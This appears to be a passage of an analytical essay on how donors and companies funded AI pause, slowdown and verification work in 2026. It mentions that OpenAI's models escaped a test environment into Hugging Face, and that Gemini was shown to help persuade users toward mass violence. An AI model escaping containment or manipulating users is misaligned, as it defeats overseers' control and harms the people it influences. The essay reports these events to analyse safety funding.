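Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, spent a little over $1 million on AI in early 2026 and none of it on pause work. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants. Three, worth $763,000, paid for testing AI models or for making test results comparable. FAR.AI received $500,000 of this to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier shown that Google's Gemini would help persuade users to endorse mass violence, and Google then cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

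The argument for these grants was that the European Union's AI Office would gain the power to enforce rules on frontier AI on 2 August but did not have enough people or methods to test for the right risks, so a grant could help before that deadline. This is a reasonable argument for preferring other work, and it resembles Karnofsky's hope that testing would lead governments to act. However, the essay never compares testing with work on a pause, so a reader can't tell whether Founders Pledge rejected a pause or never considered one.

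The other two grants are evidence against some alternative explanations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, so Founders Pledge doesn't avoid all public campaigning. Future Matters received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations. One of the testing grants was only $63,000, which suggests that the effort of assessing a small project wasn't a serious obstacle. But polling in defence of an existing government body is much safer politically than a march on Google DeepMind, so fear of damage remains a possible explanation.

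Bill Gates is a stranger case because he publicly endorsed a slowdown the day before his foundation pledged $1 billion over two years to spread the use of AI. He wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI would give "more time to ensure the benefits outweigh the harm", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access*. Of the $1 billion, 40% will go to education, 40% to healthcare, 10% to agriculture and 10% to digital projects such as language data.

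Someone can want companies to train new models more slowly and also want existing models to work in Yoruba, where speech recognition fails more than ten times as often as in English. Gates's endorsement shows that a donor can support a slowdown without funding work on it. He evidently wasn't afraid to be associated with the idea, so fear for his reputation doesn't explain the lack of a grant. His connection to Microsoft doesn't explain it well either, since a public statement from him could move opinion more than a small grant would. The simplest explanation is that his foundation works on health and poverty, and nobody there treats slowing AI as part of its job.

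### The companies ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". That day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,200 within a day. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

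The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not yet ask any company to slow down. The particular worry was AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The statement came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, so the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed checks that applied to everyone.

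Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that "they don't want a pause", and that they wanted to be able to slow down later. This position is close to the case for the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher had proposed the year before. It gave verification research support from people inside the companies, but gave protest groups much less.

Amodei went further on 12 September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, published a warning that drew more than 170 million views. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of the whole industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Donors who had declined to fund pause work to avoid sounding extreme or annoying Anthropic now had much less to fear from supporting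 a coordinated slowdown.

### Money after July 2026

Several sums look like responses to these events until one checks when the work on them began.

| Money | Amount | When it began | Could the July statement have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's grant to PauseAI US | $200,000 | Published 12 May | No |
| SFF's grants to PauseAI groups | $1.5M | Applications closed 22 April | It could only have influenced the final amounts |
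| SFF's grants to TamperSec and Ulyssean | $936,000 | Applications closed 22 April | It could only have influenced the final amounts |
| First round of Lightcone Commons | About $45M in all | Launched by 24 July | Not the launch, but perhaps the growth |
| Coefficient's Project Tailwind | No total given | Launched 9 September | Possibly |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | €50M over three to seven years | Launched 14 September | Possibly |
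| SFF's inspection prize | $5M to $20M | Probably autumn 2026 | Probably the best candidate |

The main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the hardest to interpret. The fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* had always listed September as the date for results, so the evaluators may still have been discussing PauseAI when the statement appeared, and they could have raised their scores. But the round's total was more than double its upper estimate of $28 million, which would have helped almost every applicant.

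SFF was also interested in verification before the statement. It reports giving $4.1 million for hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024, more than four times what TamperSec and Ulyssean received in 2026. Ulyssean also had an SFF grant in 2025. Some of the "verification" projects on the 2026 list concern mathematical proofs about software, which have little to do with inspecting data centres.

Another example of older support is the Packard Foundation's funding for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries. The foundation gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). The second grant was half the first, so it does not suggest a surge in funding.

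The GTR fund, which covers agreements and verification, is a better fit for pause research. It also removes some practical obstacles, since anyone can apply with a proposal of one to three pages and a CV, and the fund aims to reply within 21 days. Jan Beckers launched it two days after Amodei's essay, too soon for the essay to have caused it, and his foundation had been supporting AI safety groups since 2023. The July statement may have influenced the fund's list of subjects, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

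Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call to founders, came three days before the essay. It offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage, which would suit a new treaty or inspection team. Muehlhauser had already asked for verification projects in May, so a verification project funded through Tailwind would be better evidence that Coefficient had found the right people than that the companies had changed Coefficient's mind.

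SFF's prize is the clearest new money for something a slowdown would need. It will reward the first independently supervised inspections in which AI laboratories check one another for security risks before a model's release. Those risks include models escaping from test environments, the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus another $5 million at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders. The prize probably came after the September grant results, since SFF lists it above them. It isn't a prize for a pause, but laboratories that had learned to inspect each other for security risks would find it easier to check compliance with a limit on training.

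Government attention to pause research has grown more than government funding for it. IFP, a Washington think tank, responded to the July statement with recommendations to Congress and the administration. It wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and it wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity for verification together. These proposals don't commit any government money. AI Forge, an American programme that was accepting applications that autumn, offers universities about $1.5 million each for work on interpreting and controlling AI systems and making them more reliable, but it doesn't list international agreements among its subjects.

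Companies' pledges followed the same pattern. In September Mercor, which supplies experts and data for training AI, promised $5 million for safety research on subjects including models escaping from test environments. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for the safety and security of AI agents. Neither pledge mentions agreements or verification. This fits the explanation based on company ties, because Mercor and Nvidia sell to AI laboratories and would lose business in a pause. It also fits a simple preference for technical research, which companies funded long before July.

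If fear of sounding extreme had been the main obstacle, the events of the summer should have led donors to fund advocacy fairly quickly. The only large grant to a pause campaign came from a round that had closed to applicants three months before the statement. This is only mild evidence against the fear explanation, because big funders take months to act and most had published little by 1 November. Donors' ties to companies would explain the modest new funding for inspections and verification, and a shortage of staff would explain the slow response.

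The first Lightcone Commons round could be a sharper test of how much the choice of evaluators matters. Oliver Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, promised "no vetoes or constraints" on recommendations, unlike SFF's process. The evaluators include Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both want to halt the race to superintelligence. The round grew from an expected $20 million or so to about $45 million, but Lightcone had published no list of recipients by 1 November. If pause groups applied and received several million dollars, the choice of evaluators would look very important. If they applied and received little even from these evaluators, it would be harder to dismiss the judgement that other work does more good as timidity or self-interest.
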